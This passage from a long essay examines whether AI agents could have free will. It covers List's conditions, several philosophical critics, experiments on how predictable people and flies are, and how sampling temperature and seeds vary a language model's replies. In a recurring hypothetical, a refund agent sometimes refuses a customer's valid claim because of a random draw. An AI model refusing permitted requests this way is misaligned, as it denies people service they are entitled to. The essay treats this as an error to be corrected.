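List can answer the sceptic's objection that the second future is only ignorance, like that of the observer in the windowless room. The observer's description of the neighbour is incomplete because it omits the weather, which was one of her reasons. The digit in the generator is not something the agent believes or wants, so a complete agent-level description omits it. However, a lottery drum also has several possible futures if the description omits the positions of the balls. Macro-level possibilities are therefore common, and List relies on the other two conditions to exclude the drum.

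For the third condition, List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention is the cause that makes the difference if he would not raise his arm without it, and would raise it with the same intention in other similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to be that cause, because he could have had the same intention with his neurons in a slightly different state. Similarly, the refund agent controls the payment if it pays whenever it intends to, and not otherwise, even if the underlying machine changes slightly.

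The two conditions are compatible in the example because they apply at different times. The possibilities are open while the agent weighs the request, and control begins once it has formed an intention. If the agent intended to pay but sometimes sent a refusal instead, it would be less predictable and also have less control.

### Predictable choices and simple machines

List holds that predictability doesn't threaten free will. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends know he will order something else in a restaurant, but the choice is still his. He says the same of Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. Dennett had used Luther to argue that a free choice doesn't need alternatives. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values.

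This raises a difficulty about what List means by an alternative. If his dislike of alcohol is part of his macro-state, and he always acts on it, then his macro-state appears to allow only one order. He could answer that wine is still possible because it is on the menu and he considers it. Intentional explanations do attribute several options to an agent and explain why it picked one. But an option on a menu is different from a next state that the macro-state allows. If options on a menu count as alternatives, an agent can have alternatives even if it is determined at every level, and the four-state example is unnecessary.

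List also had to explain why simple machines lack free will, since a chess program considers the legal moves and selects the best by its own measure. He argues that we can describe the program just as well without agency, as a set of board positions and a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. We could likewise describe a thermostat as believing that the room is too cold, but we don't need to. List ascribes free will only where viewing the system as choosing explains more.

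The answer is convincing for the thermostat, because one sentence describes its whole rule. It is less convincing for the chess program, because writing down its rule without mentioning its goal would take an entry for each of more than 10⁴⁰ positions. List concedes in a footnote that a rule that has to mention the goal may not really have eliminated talk of choice. He could still deny the program free will because it can represent so little, but that would be a different argument.

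List weakened his test when he revised the paper. In the late 2024 draft, he required that viewing a system as a choosing agent be "explanatorily indispensable". In the 2025 text, he requires only good explanatory reasons for viewing it that way, which people can have even if they could explain the system without doing so. He also added a discussion of consciousness, which he regards as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will.

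Any free will in a language model would belong to the whole system that makes the choices, not to the computer it runs on, just as a person has free will and her brain doesn't. A system that acts only when prompted may still be free while it is active, just as an animal's agency is only dormant while it hibernates.

### Do any present agents qualify?

List left open which systems pass. *Does AI Have Free Will?*, published by Neuroscience News in 2025, reports that the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela went further and concluded that agents built on language models have "functional free will". He considers two cases, Voyager and Spitenik. Voyager is an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. It uses a language model to set itself tasks, break them into plans, and change the plans when the game's feedback shows that they are failing. Spitenik is an imaginary assassin drone. Martela argues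 that the only workable way to explain either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He adds that this does not imply that either is conscious or can alter physical chains of causes.

Nobody has built Spitenik, so it can't count as evidence about present machines. Voyager is a better case. If it makes a stone pickaxe and then looks for iron, the natural explanation is that it plans to mine iron and needs the pickaxe first. A spectator would not learn that from a list of the model's multiplications. But although Voyager chooses its own tasks, its programmers gave it the overall aim those tasks serve, which is to discover as many different things as it can.

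Philosophers disagree about whether language models can have free will. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, bases a definition of free will on Dennett's compatibilism and on responsiveness to reasons, so that deterministic language models can be candidates. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, replies that a model's words have meaning only because people give it to them, and that a model does not commit itself to what it outputs. Keshet also argues that choosing tokens at random makes replies vary without making any of them a choice. Porter can accept this, because a compatibilist definition does not depend on randomness, so their disagreement is about whether a program could ever mean what it writes.

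### Kokko's luck objection

In *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, Kokko (2023) argues that List's macro-level possibilities bring back the luck objection. Kokko imagines someone who correctly sees that she has good reasons to choose A rather than B. If her reasons do not determine her choice, she may choose B anyway, and to that extent she is worse at acting on her reasons. A one-in-a-million chance of choosing B would do her almost no harm, but no good either.

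The refund agent has this problem in state 2. It has seen the photograph and knows the rules, and both favour paying, but it then forms the intention to refuse because of a digit that has nothing to do with the lamp.

List and Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that an action is free only if the agent also endorses it. Luther could have recanted, but he could not have endorsed doing so, so recanting would not have been a free act. Kokko finds it strange that Luther's stand counts as free on this account even though, however convinced he was, he might have recanted for no reason.

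Kokko would keep the set of options open and make the choice among them deterministic. If one option is best by the agent's own reasons, the agent takes it. In the example, both state 1 and state 2 would then lead to state 3, and refusing would be possible only in the sense that the agent considers it and would have refused a customer with no evidence. This also removes the difficulty about List's drinks. But the account loses its libertarian part, since a complete macro-level description now leaves only one future. Chance could still settle ties, such as between two equally good couriers for the new lamp, without making the agent less responsive to reasons.

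### Consciousness and goals of its own

Gholami and Hosseini (2026), in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, accept List's conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They think he has described only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly, and they place current language models at this level. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values. They hold that only a conscious being with emotions such as guilt and pride can do this, because nothing matters to a system without feelings. Moral responsibility comes at a third level, which adds sensitivity to norms.

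Their point about goals identifies a gap in List's conditions. An agent could satisfy all three while refusing every customer it expected to give up, if the shop had given it that aim. Somebody could test separately whether the agent could come to reject the aim. The link to consciousness is less secure. If the agent stopped applying the rule and explained why it was unfair, that wouldn't show whether it felt anything. The research they cite on when people ascribe free will to robots is evidence about people's concept of free will, and it can't settle what revising a goal requires.

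Gholami and Hosseini also accuse List of treating macro-level descriptions as convenient summaries without causal power. This misreads him, since his third condition requires high-level states to be the causes that make the difference.

Others use imaginary cases to separate consciousness from free will. An article on the website Towards AI describes a woman whose actions are directed by a hidden controller. She can still see yellow, so she is sentient, but intuitively she lacks free will. A philosophical zombie, which acts exactly like a person but has no experiences, might face choices and make them freely. Anyone who thinks that deciding requires feeling will reject the zombie example, so it does little to settle whether free will requires consciousness.

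In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), the biologist Keith Farnsworth wrote that the main thing present robots lack for free will is being a "Kantian whole". The phrase comes from Kant's idea of an organism, whose parts exist by means of one another and for the sake of the whole. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* gives Farnsworth's definition of free will, which has five conditions. There must be a definite entity, it must have workable alternatives, and nothing must prevent it from taking at least two of them. Its will must come from a non-random process inside it, and it could act otherwise in similar circumstances if that process had produced a different will.

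A cell repairs its own membrane and makes the parts that do the repairing. The refund agent does neither and relies on a company to supply its electricity and replace its broken chips. Farnsworth's requirement explains why an organism's goals are its own, since it must pursue some of them to go on existing. But making freedom depend on self-maintenance is odd, because a patient kept alive by machines can still decide whether to see a visitor.

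### Accounts that require unpredictability

A few writers on AI tie free will to unpredictability. List names Alžběta Krausová and Hananel Hazan's *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) as one example. *Free will as structured unpredictability* (2026) defines free will as a capacity for choice "beyond deterministic prediction". Such choices must depart from what their causes would lead one to expect, while still making ethical, cultural or creative sense.

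The second requirement excludes coin tosses, which improves on unpredictability alone. But the first still makes a person's freedom depend on who is trying to predict her. List would be free when he orders a drink in front of strangers and unfree in front of his friends, although nothing about him had changed. If the definition instead requires that no possible predictor could succeed, nobody has yet shown that people meet it. A language model with a known seed would not meet it, whatever its capacities.

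These writers may have noticed something true, since people often surprise others by responding to circumstances the others haven't seen. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, that responsiveness matters for responsibility whether or not it surprises anyone.

### Sceptics and designers

Free-will sceptics set a condition that neither people nor machines can meet. Galen Strawson's argument, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), runs as follows:

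1. People do what they do because of the way they are.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must therefore be ultimately responsible for the way they are.
3. For that, they would have to have chosen the way they are, using principles of choice that they already had.
4. They would then have to be responsible for those principles too, and so on without end.

The argument works whether or not determinism is true, and it applies equally to the refund agent. Even if the agent rewrote its own goals, it would do so by standards that came from its training. Compatibilists usually accept the argument's steps but deny that people need this ultimate kind of responsibility to deserve blame.

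Derk Pereboom argues for scepticism in *Living without Free Will* (2001) with four cases, in all of which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum has no irresistible urge, endorses his desire to kill her, and would act differently if he had strong enough reasons. He therefore satisfies Frankfurt's conditions and Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that he respond to reasons. The cases differ in how he came to be selfish:

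1. Neuroscientists made him and control his reasoning from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists made him and programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him so strictly as a child that he reasons selfishly.
4. He grew up normally in a determined world.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible. If so, he isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

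Alfred Mele's version, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), has a single designer, a goddess called Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the full state of a deterministic world and its laws, so she creates a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man who will bring the event about after careful thought. If Ernie isn't free, it is hard to see why anybody else in that world would be.

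Training a language model resembles the programming in the second case and the strict upbringing in the third, because the company that makes the model rewards some replies and discourages others until the model behaves as the company wants. The shop then adds its own instructions to the text that the model reads before every request. This comes closer to the first case, although the instructions work by giving the agent reasons, and the agent may be able to refuse the worst instructions.

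Unlike Diana, the engineers can't foresee everything the model will do, but this doesn't make the model any freer than Ernie. Diana's foresight affects how much she is to blame, not how much control Ernie has. If she had made the same zygote by accident, with no idea what would become of it, he would have deliberated in the same way and had the same control over his actions.

Compatibilists have two main replies. The philosopher Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. He starts with the ordinary Plum and says it is at least reasonable to think that this Plum may be responsible. He then argues that if no step between the cases makes a difference, the manipulated Plum may be responsible too, provided that he really meets the compatibilist's conditions. The other reply is that history matters. Fischer and Ravizza require that a person has made his way of reasoning his own, and the manipulated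 Plum never had a chance to do that, whereas most people acquire their values gradually and can question some in the light of others.

Under the first reply, it doesn't matter that others chose the refund agent's goals, only whether the agent can weigh reasons well. The second reply depends on whether the agent has ever been in a position to question those goals. A model that received all its values before it could assess any of them is worse off in this respect than most children. This could change if engineers let a model keep what it learned from experience and revise its aims, although Strawson would object that its first standards would still come from the engineers.

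| Account | What it asks for | How the refund agent does | Part played by unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | A desire about which of one's desires should win | It can describe one, which is weak evidence that it has one | None |
| Fischer and Ravizza | A mechanism that responds to reasons and is one's own | It may respond to reasons; ownership is doubtful | None, and erratic answers count against it |
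| List | Agency, alternatives and causal control | A serious candidate | None |
| Gholami and Hosseini | The ability to revise ultimate goals, with consciousness | Fails | None |
| Farnsworth | A non-random will inside a self-maintaining whole | Fails | None |
| *Free will as structured unpredictability* | Meaningful choices that defy prediction | Depends on the predictor | Essential |
| Kane | Some undetermined choices that form one's character | Fails; a quantum source would add only chance | A by-product of undetermined choices |
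| Strawson | Responsibility for being the way one is | Fails, like everyone | None |
| Pereboom | Being the source of one's actions, free of outside determination and luck | Fails, as people probably do | None |

### Responsibility and moral status

If the agent wrongly refuses the woman her refund, somebody should correct the mistake, but the accounts differ on who is to blame. List separates free will, which helps explain behaviour, from moral responsibility, which also requires the capacity for moral thought. Many animals may choose what to do without having that capacity. The agent could likewise refuse the refund freely without being blameworthy.

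Kokko argues that it makes sense to hold an agent responsible only if it can treat being held responsible as a reason to act better. The shop could find out whether complaints change what its agent does next time. Pereboom would also accept responding to people's wrongdoing in order to improve their behavior. He thinks that nobody deserves blame, but that society may still protect itself from dangerous people and try to reform them. When engineers restrict or retrain a faulty agent, they already treat it as Pereboom thinks we should treat a criminal, although a criminal has interests that limit what may be done to him.

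Martela suggests that responsibility may pass from developers to the agents. Gholami and Hosseini fear that companies will exploit this idea by claiming that "the system decided, not us". That would be a poor excuse even if the agent were free. A shop assistant who cheats a customer acts freely, but the customer can still hold the shop responsible for what he did on its behalf.

Unpredictability does affect the company's share of the blame. People usually judge negligence by what somebody could reasonably have foreseen, so a developer may have an excuse for a failure that no test would have revealed. The excuse is weaker if the developer knew that the agent was erratic and let it handle customers' money anyway.

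A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. It can have this status without being responsible for its actions, as a baby does. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon have moral status. It considers two routes to that status, consciousness and *robust agency*, and the second may be enough even in a system that feels nothing.

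Long, Sebo and colleagues distinguished several levels of robust agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through states like beliefs and desires, which is close to List's first condition. A reflective agent can also consider those states and endorse or reject them, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. A rational agent can assess whether its beliefs and aims are justified. They recommended that companies acknowledge the question of whether AI systems have moral status, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. They did not claim that any existing system has moral status.

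The same experiments could therefore bear on both free will and moral status. If an engineer found a state in the refund agent that made it reject one of its own aims, this would support the claim that it has free will on Frankfurt's account and be evidence of reflective agency. However, the lowest level of agency is probably not enough for moral status. List argues that corporations also meet his three conditions, since economists explain what a firm does by its goals and options. Few people think that dissolving a firm wrongs the firm itself, as distinct from its owners, staff and customers. Someone who thinks that robust agency can give a machine moral status without consciousness has to explain what a reflective machine has that a well-run company lacks.

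## Experiments on how predictable people and animals are

Most accounts of free will allow free people to be predictable. Experimenters have measured how predictable people are, and their results seem to conflict. Phone records suggest that a good enough forecaster could predict a person's location more than 90% of the time, yet teams of researchers with years of data on thousands of families could hardly predict how the children's lives would turn out.

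### Brain signals before a movement

In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. They watched a clock and noted when they first felt the urge, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, the volunteers reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but an electrical change called the *readiness potential* appeared about 550 milliseconds before it. Many readers concluded that the brain had decided about a third of a second before the person knew.

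Libet's experiments did not predict movements. The readiness potential is too faint to see in a single recording, so he averaged about 40, aligned to the moment the wrist moved. This method uses only brain activity that ended in a movement, so it can't show how often the same activity occurs without one. The volunteers also had only one movement to make. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* points out that the signal might help to cause a decision without determining which option the person picks.

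Aaron Schurger and two colleagues offered another explanation of the signal in 2012. In their model, a level of brain activity x changes over each short interval Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise.

Here I is a weak, constant push to move, which comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is the rate at which the activity leaks away. Without noise, x would settle at I/k. The threshold for moving is a little higher, so the person moves only when a random fluctuation carries x over it. Since x changes gradually, it has usually been climbing for a while before it crosses. Averaging the activity before many crossings therefore produces a smooth ramp, even though the person had made no decision when the ramp began. The average leaves out the many similar rises that fell back before reaching the threshold.

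Schurger's team tested this by playing clicks at unexpected moments and asking volunteers to press a button as soon as they heard one. If the activity fluctuates constantly, it will sometimes be near the threshold when a click sounds, and the presses that follow those clicks should be the quickest. The recordings did show a drift like the readiness potential before the quickest presses, although the volunteers could not have known a click was coming. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, this account puts the decision to move about 150 milliseconds before the action, close to when people say they become aware of the decision.

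The noise in the model is statistically random, but it could still be determined. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) later examined a version in which the noise persists over time, as noise in the nervous system does. *Probing for intentions* reports that researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential reflects.

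In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues forecast *which* action a person would choose. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button with the left or right index finger whenever they liked. Letters changed on a screen, and the volunteers reported which letter was showing when they made up their minds. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains, a program first learned which patterns of brain activity went with each button, then predicted new presses better than chance several seconds before the volunteers were aware of deciding. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner, looking at the area near the front of the brain where the earliest predictive activity had appeared.

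The accuracy usually quoted for the 2008 study is about 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. If the errors fall equally on both buttons, the uncertainty left after reading the scan is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits,

out of the 1 bit that a coin toss carries. The scan therefore removed about 3 per cent of the uncertainty. A slight leaning towards one finger, which the person could still go against, would explain that much. The result does count against the idea that nothing in the brain favours either button until the moment of awareness, but few libertarians need that idea. Kane, for example, allows the chances of an undetermined choice to be unequal.

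### Where people go and how their lives turn out

In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), the physicist Chaoming Song and colleagues studied the movements of 50,000 mobile-phone users over three months, using the phone company's records of which tower handled each call or message. They estimated how uncertain each user's location in the next hour would be to someone who knew everywhere that user had been. For a typical user, the uncertainty was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2^0.8, or about 1.7, equally likely places.

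They then worked out how often the best possible forecaster could be right. If a person visits N places, and Π is the highest possible success rate, then

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the best guess is correct. The second applies when the guess is wrong and the person could be in any of the other N − 1 places. For someone who visits 75 places, a success rate of 0.93 gives 0.37 + 0.43 = 0.80 bits, so 0.8 bits of uncertainty corresponds to a limit of 93 per cent. The average limit in the study was also 93 per cent, and it varied little between people who stayed near home and people who travelled widely.

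The 93 per cent figure is an upper limit on the accuracy of forecasts made from phone records alone, and no forecaster actually achieved it. Someone with other information, such as a friend who knows about a dental appointment, might exceed it. The forecasts are also coarse, since they place a user only within the area served by a phone tower, which may be several square kilometres. People also spend many hours of the week asleep at home or at work. Guessing the place where a user most often was at that hour of the week would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.

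The Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, asked researchers to predict six outcomes for fifteen-year-olds and their families from data collected up to the child's ninth year. The data came from a study that had followed several thousand American families since the birth of a child, and included thousands of facts about each family. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams submitted predictions, which the organisers scored on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen.

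The score was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the forecast) / (squared errors of giving every family the average).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no more accurate than predicting the average outcome scores 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model that used four facts about each family.

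A percentage of correct answers would have been misleading here. For example, only 6 per cent of the families used to build the models had been evicted, so a prediction that no family would be evicted would be right about 94 per cent of the time. That is higher than Song's 93 per cent, but it would not identify a single evicted family.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in depth to find out why the forecasts failed. One difficulty was that the data stopped when the children were nine. A parent's death or a good teacher in the next six years could change a child's grades, and no analysis of the earlier records could reveal such events.

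### Simulated people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on this text. They used 90 per cent of the participants for training and tested Centaur on the rest. Centaur predicted each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

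Each model's score was its average surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, unadjusted Llama 0.58, and cognitive scientists' specialised models 0.56. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the specialised models. A model's average surprise cannot be lower than the unpredictability that remains given the information it has. Centaur's score, about 0.63 bits, is therefore an upper limit on how unpredictable each choice was, on average, given the instructions and the participant's earlier choices.

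Centaur also predicted people's responses in experiments that differed from those in its training. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another tested logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. In a study of economic games, Centaur was 64 per cent accurate at predicting human responses but only 35 per cent accurate at predicting those of an artificial agent with matching statistics.

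Predicting the next choice is easier than imitating a whole session. Musslick (2025) distinguishes forecasting each response from the person's real history from producing a believable sequence without that history. Binz and colleagues had tried the harder task on three experiments by feeding Centaur its own choices. In one, a participant makes a first choice that usually leads to a particular second step, where she may find a reward. Some people repeat a first choice that was just rewarded, while others plan by working out which first choice leads where. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same mixture. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for this planning, so similar behaviour doesn't show that it works as people do. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*,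 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also found differences in behaviour, with Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably unlike people's.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needed to understand the experiments. They took the four tasks on which it best matched people and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two. They concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

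The misleading instruction is a weak test of this. The text still showed a participant who often pressed other keys, so a good predictor had reason to disregard the instruction. The list of bare choices is better evidence. In at least two experiments, the sequence of participants' past choices was enough to predict them better than a specialised model did, even though that model knew what the task was. This is a serious problem for using Centaur to explain how people think, but not for using it only to predict what they will do next.

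Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict how individuals would respond to surveys and experiments. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered again, which showed how consistent their own responses were. The researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) facts about one person at a time and asked it to answer as that person would.

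| How someone could predict a person's survey answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 35% |
| Give the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often express such results as a share of people's own consistency. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives 85 per cent for agents built from interviews. This overstates how well the agents predict individuals, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75 per cent (59.3/79.5). A better measure is how much of the gap between the common answer's score and people's own consistency a model closes. Agents built from interviews close half of it, and agents built from both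 interviews and surveys close two-thirds.

A forecaster can sometimes predict a person's answer more accurately than by repeating her earlier one, so people's own consistency isn't a true ceiling on prediction either. Suppose a woman is undecided about a question and says yes 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Her answers on two occasions will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time.

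The interviews did not help the model predict choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 given only demographic facts and 0.29 given the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the first and second rounds. The simulated people behaved more like rational earners than the real ones did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money is at stake.

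### Why the results fit together

A person's location next Tuesday can be easy to predict even if their life at fifteen is impossible to forecast, because the two predictions differ in how far ahead they look and what the forecaster knows. Song's upper limit applies to predicting where someone will be in the next hour, given their routine. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had to predict outcomes six years ahead without seeing what happened in between.

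The baselines also differ. Soon's volunteers had no reason to prefer either button, so only a leaning or a habit could make their choices predictable. In a survey, a person's reasons are often on record. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and allowed it to be inferred for about four more in ten. For example, someone who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

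A low score also does not necessarily mean that people chose at random. Centaur predicted the same participants' choices better than the specialised models did, so part of what had looked like noise was a pattern that those models had not captured.

### People who try to be random

People who try to be unpredictable usually fail. When asked to invent a series of coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs. About 77 per cent of real series of twenty tosses contain four or more heads or tails in a row, but many people would find such a run suspicious. If someone switches on 60 per cent of turns, an opponent who always bets on a switch will be right 60 per cent of the time, which matches the accuracy of the predictions from Soon's brain scans.

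The mathematician Claude Shannon built a machine in 1953 that exploited such habits. A player chose left or right, and the machine tried to guess which. It recorded whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had repeated or changed his choice between them, which gives eight possible situations. For each situation, it stored what the player had done the last two times it arose. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random. This small memory was enough to beat most players over a long game.

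A player who knew the design could beat it. Whenever his last two actions in a situation were the same, he could work out the machine's bet and do the opposite, which was certain to win. His last two actions would then differ, so the machine would guess at random the next time, and he would win half the time. By repeating his latest action on that turn, he could make the machine predictable again. He would therefore win 100 per cent and 50 per cent of the time by turns, an average of 75 per cent. Each side could exploit the other only as long as it had the better model of its opponent. (Language models have favourites too when asked to pick at random.)

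Behaving unpredictably is partly a skill that people can learn with feedback. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?* (1986), the psychologist Allen Neuringer had students type long series of 1s and 2s on a computer. At first the series were clearly not random. He then showed the students their scores on several statistical tests after each series, and with a great deal of practice they produced series that were indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers on those tests.

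Animals can also learn to behave unpredictably. In 1985 Suzanne Page and Neuringer rewarded pigeons for pecking a sequence on two keys only if it differed from their recent sequences, and the birds varied their pecking widely. They varied it much less when rewards came equally often but didn't depend on variety.

### Fruit flies with nothing to respond to

The pigeons had a reason to vary their behavior, but Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, studied fruit flies that had nothing to react to. They glued each fly to a small hook attached to an instrument that measured its attempts to turn, and surrounded the fly with a white drum. Thirteen flies flew like this for half an hour each. The drum stayed the same whatever they did, yet they kept making sudden turns to the left and right. For comparison, another 13 flies could steer by a single black stripe, and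 13 more flew in an evenly patterned drum that they could also turn.

Maye and colleagues wanted to know whether the turns were just noise from an imperfect nervous system. They compared the intervals between turns with several kinds of random process:

- In a *Poisson process*, a turn is equally likely at every moment, as with the clicks of a Geiger counter near a steady source. The flies' intervals differed significantly from this and included too many long gaps.
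- In a *Cox process*, the rate of turning itself changes at random. This does produce long gaps. But shuffling the intervals of a Cox process makes no important difference, whereas shuffling the flies' intervals destroyed a pattern in their order. What a fly did depended partly on its earlier turns.
- In a *branched Poisson process*, several random processes drive one another in a chain. Even the version that came closest had weaker long-range connections than the flies' turns.

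Finally, Maye and colleagues used one part of each recording to forecast the rest. The forecasts improved when the equations allowed small differences to have disproportionate effects, as in a chaotic system. They concluded that the fly's turns come mainly from an unstable system in its brain, with some noise added.

They call the flies' behaviour "indeterministic", meaning that nobody can predict it exactly, but they say the processes behind it may well be deterministic.

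The evidence that the turns are not simple noise is stronger than the evidence for what produces them. Ruling out three random processes leaves others possible, and the computer model that Maye and colleagues built for comparison showed the unstable pattern only under settings at which its output no longer looked like a fly's. Another experiment raises doubts about the brain's role in such searching. *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion* reports that fly larvae whose brain activity had been blocked still crawled in the mixture of many short and a few long stretches that is theoretically best for finding scattered food. This result may not apply to flying adults, but circuits outside the brain can evidently produce a useful pattern of variation.

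Björn Brembs, one of the biologists behind the 2007 study, has argued that controlled variability is a biological trait that evolution shapes like any other. In a 2011 paper he proposed that scientists treat free will as a capacity that animals have to different degrees, and drop the idea of an uncaused will. In his view, the same nervous system needs to be predictable for some tasks and unpredictable for others. A male house fly chasing a female copies her turns with a delay of about 30 milliseconds, which requires a quick and reliable response to what he sees, but the female is safer if he can't anticipate her. Brembs also argued that by acting differently and checking what happens, an animal can learn which changes around it are its own doing.

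*Collective action or individual choice* (Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues, 2021), a later study from Brembs's laboratory, found variation even in flies' attraction to light, which biologists had regarded as a rigid reflex. When flies had to choose between a bright and a dark arm of a maze, about 70 per cent chose the bright one. The researchers retested the bright-choosing and dark-choosing flies separately and concluded that the choice reflects both a lasting individual tendency and spontaneity.

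Calling this capacity free will goes beyond the evidence. Unpredictable turning may be useful to a free agent, but the experiments don't show that a fly considers alternatives or acts for reasons it could reconsider. They do show that behaviour can be both adaptive and unpredictable. The fleeing female varies her turns because she is being chased, and this helps her get away. Someone who knew she was being chased could predict that she would dodge, but not which way. Her turns don't have to come from undetermined events in her brain, as long as the male cannot work them out in 30 milliseconds.

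## Why a language model gives different answers to the same prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because of the random draw of each token, rounding errors in the arithmetic, or text that the user never sees. Engineers can usually find the cause because they can stop the model at any step and read every number in it, whereas biologists can only infer what makes a fly turn.

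### The random draw

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores before the function is applied, so the top token gains.

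| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Uncertainty about the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 bits |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs handle that setting separately and simply take the top token.

To draw a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and chooses the token whose stretch contains it. At a temperature of 1, the number 0.70 falls in the second token's stretch, which runs from 0.67 to 0.91. At a temperature of 0.5, the same number falls in the first token's stretch.

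The random number used to pick each token normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, so the seed determines it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, show why two copies of a model give the same whole reply if they have the same prompt and seed and their arithmetic matches exactly. Both copies pick the same first token, which puts them in the same position for the next one, and so on to the end.

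If nobody sets a seed, the computer usually gets one from its operating system, which derives it from the timing of events and hardware noise. Some of that noise may be truly undetermined, but it affects the reply only through the seed.

A single random draw matters more when the model acts as an agent. In an invented example, Hydari and Iqbal assign probabilities to a customer-service agent's four possible first moves: looking up the order (0.64), passing the case to a person (0.20), asking a question (0.14) and refusing the request (0.02). About one customer in fifty would get a refusal because of the draw.

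### Rounding errors and other people's requests

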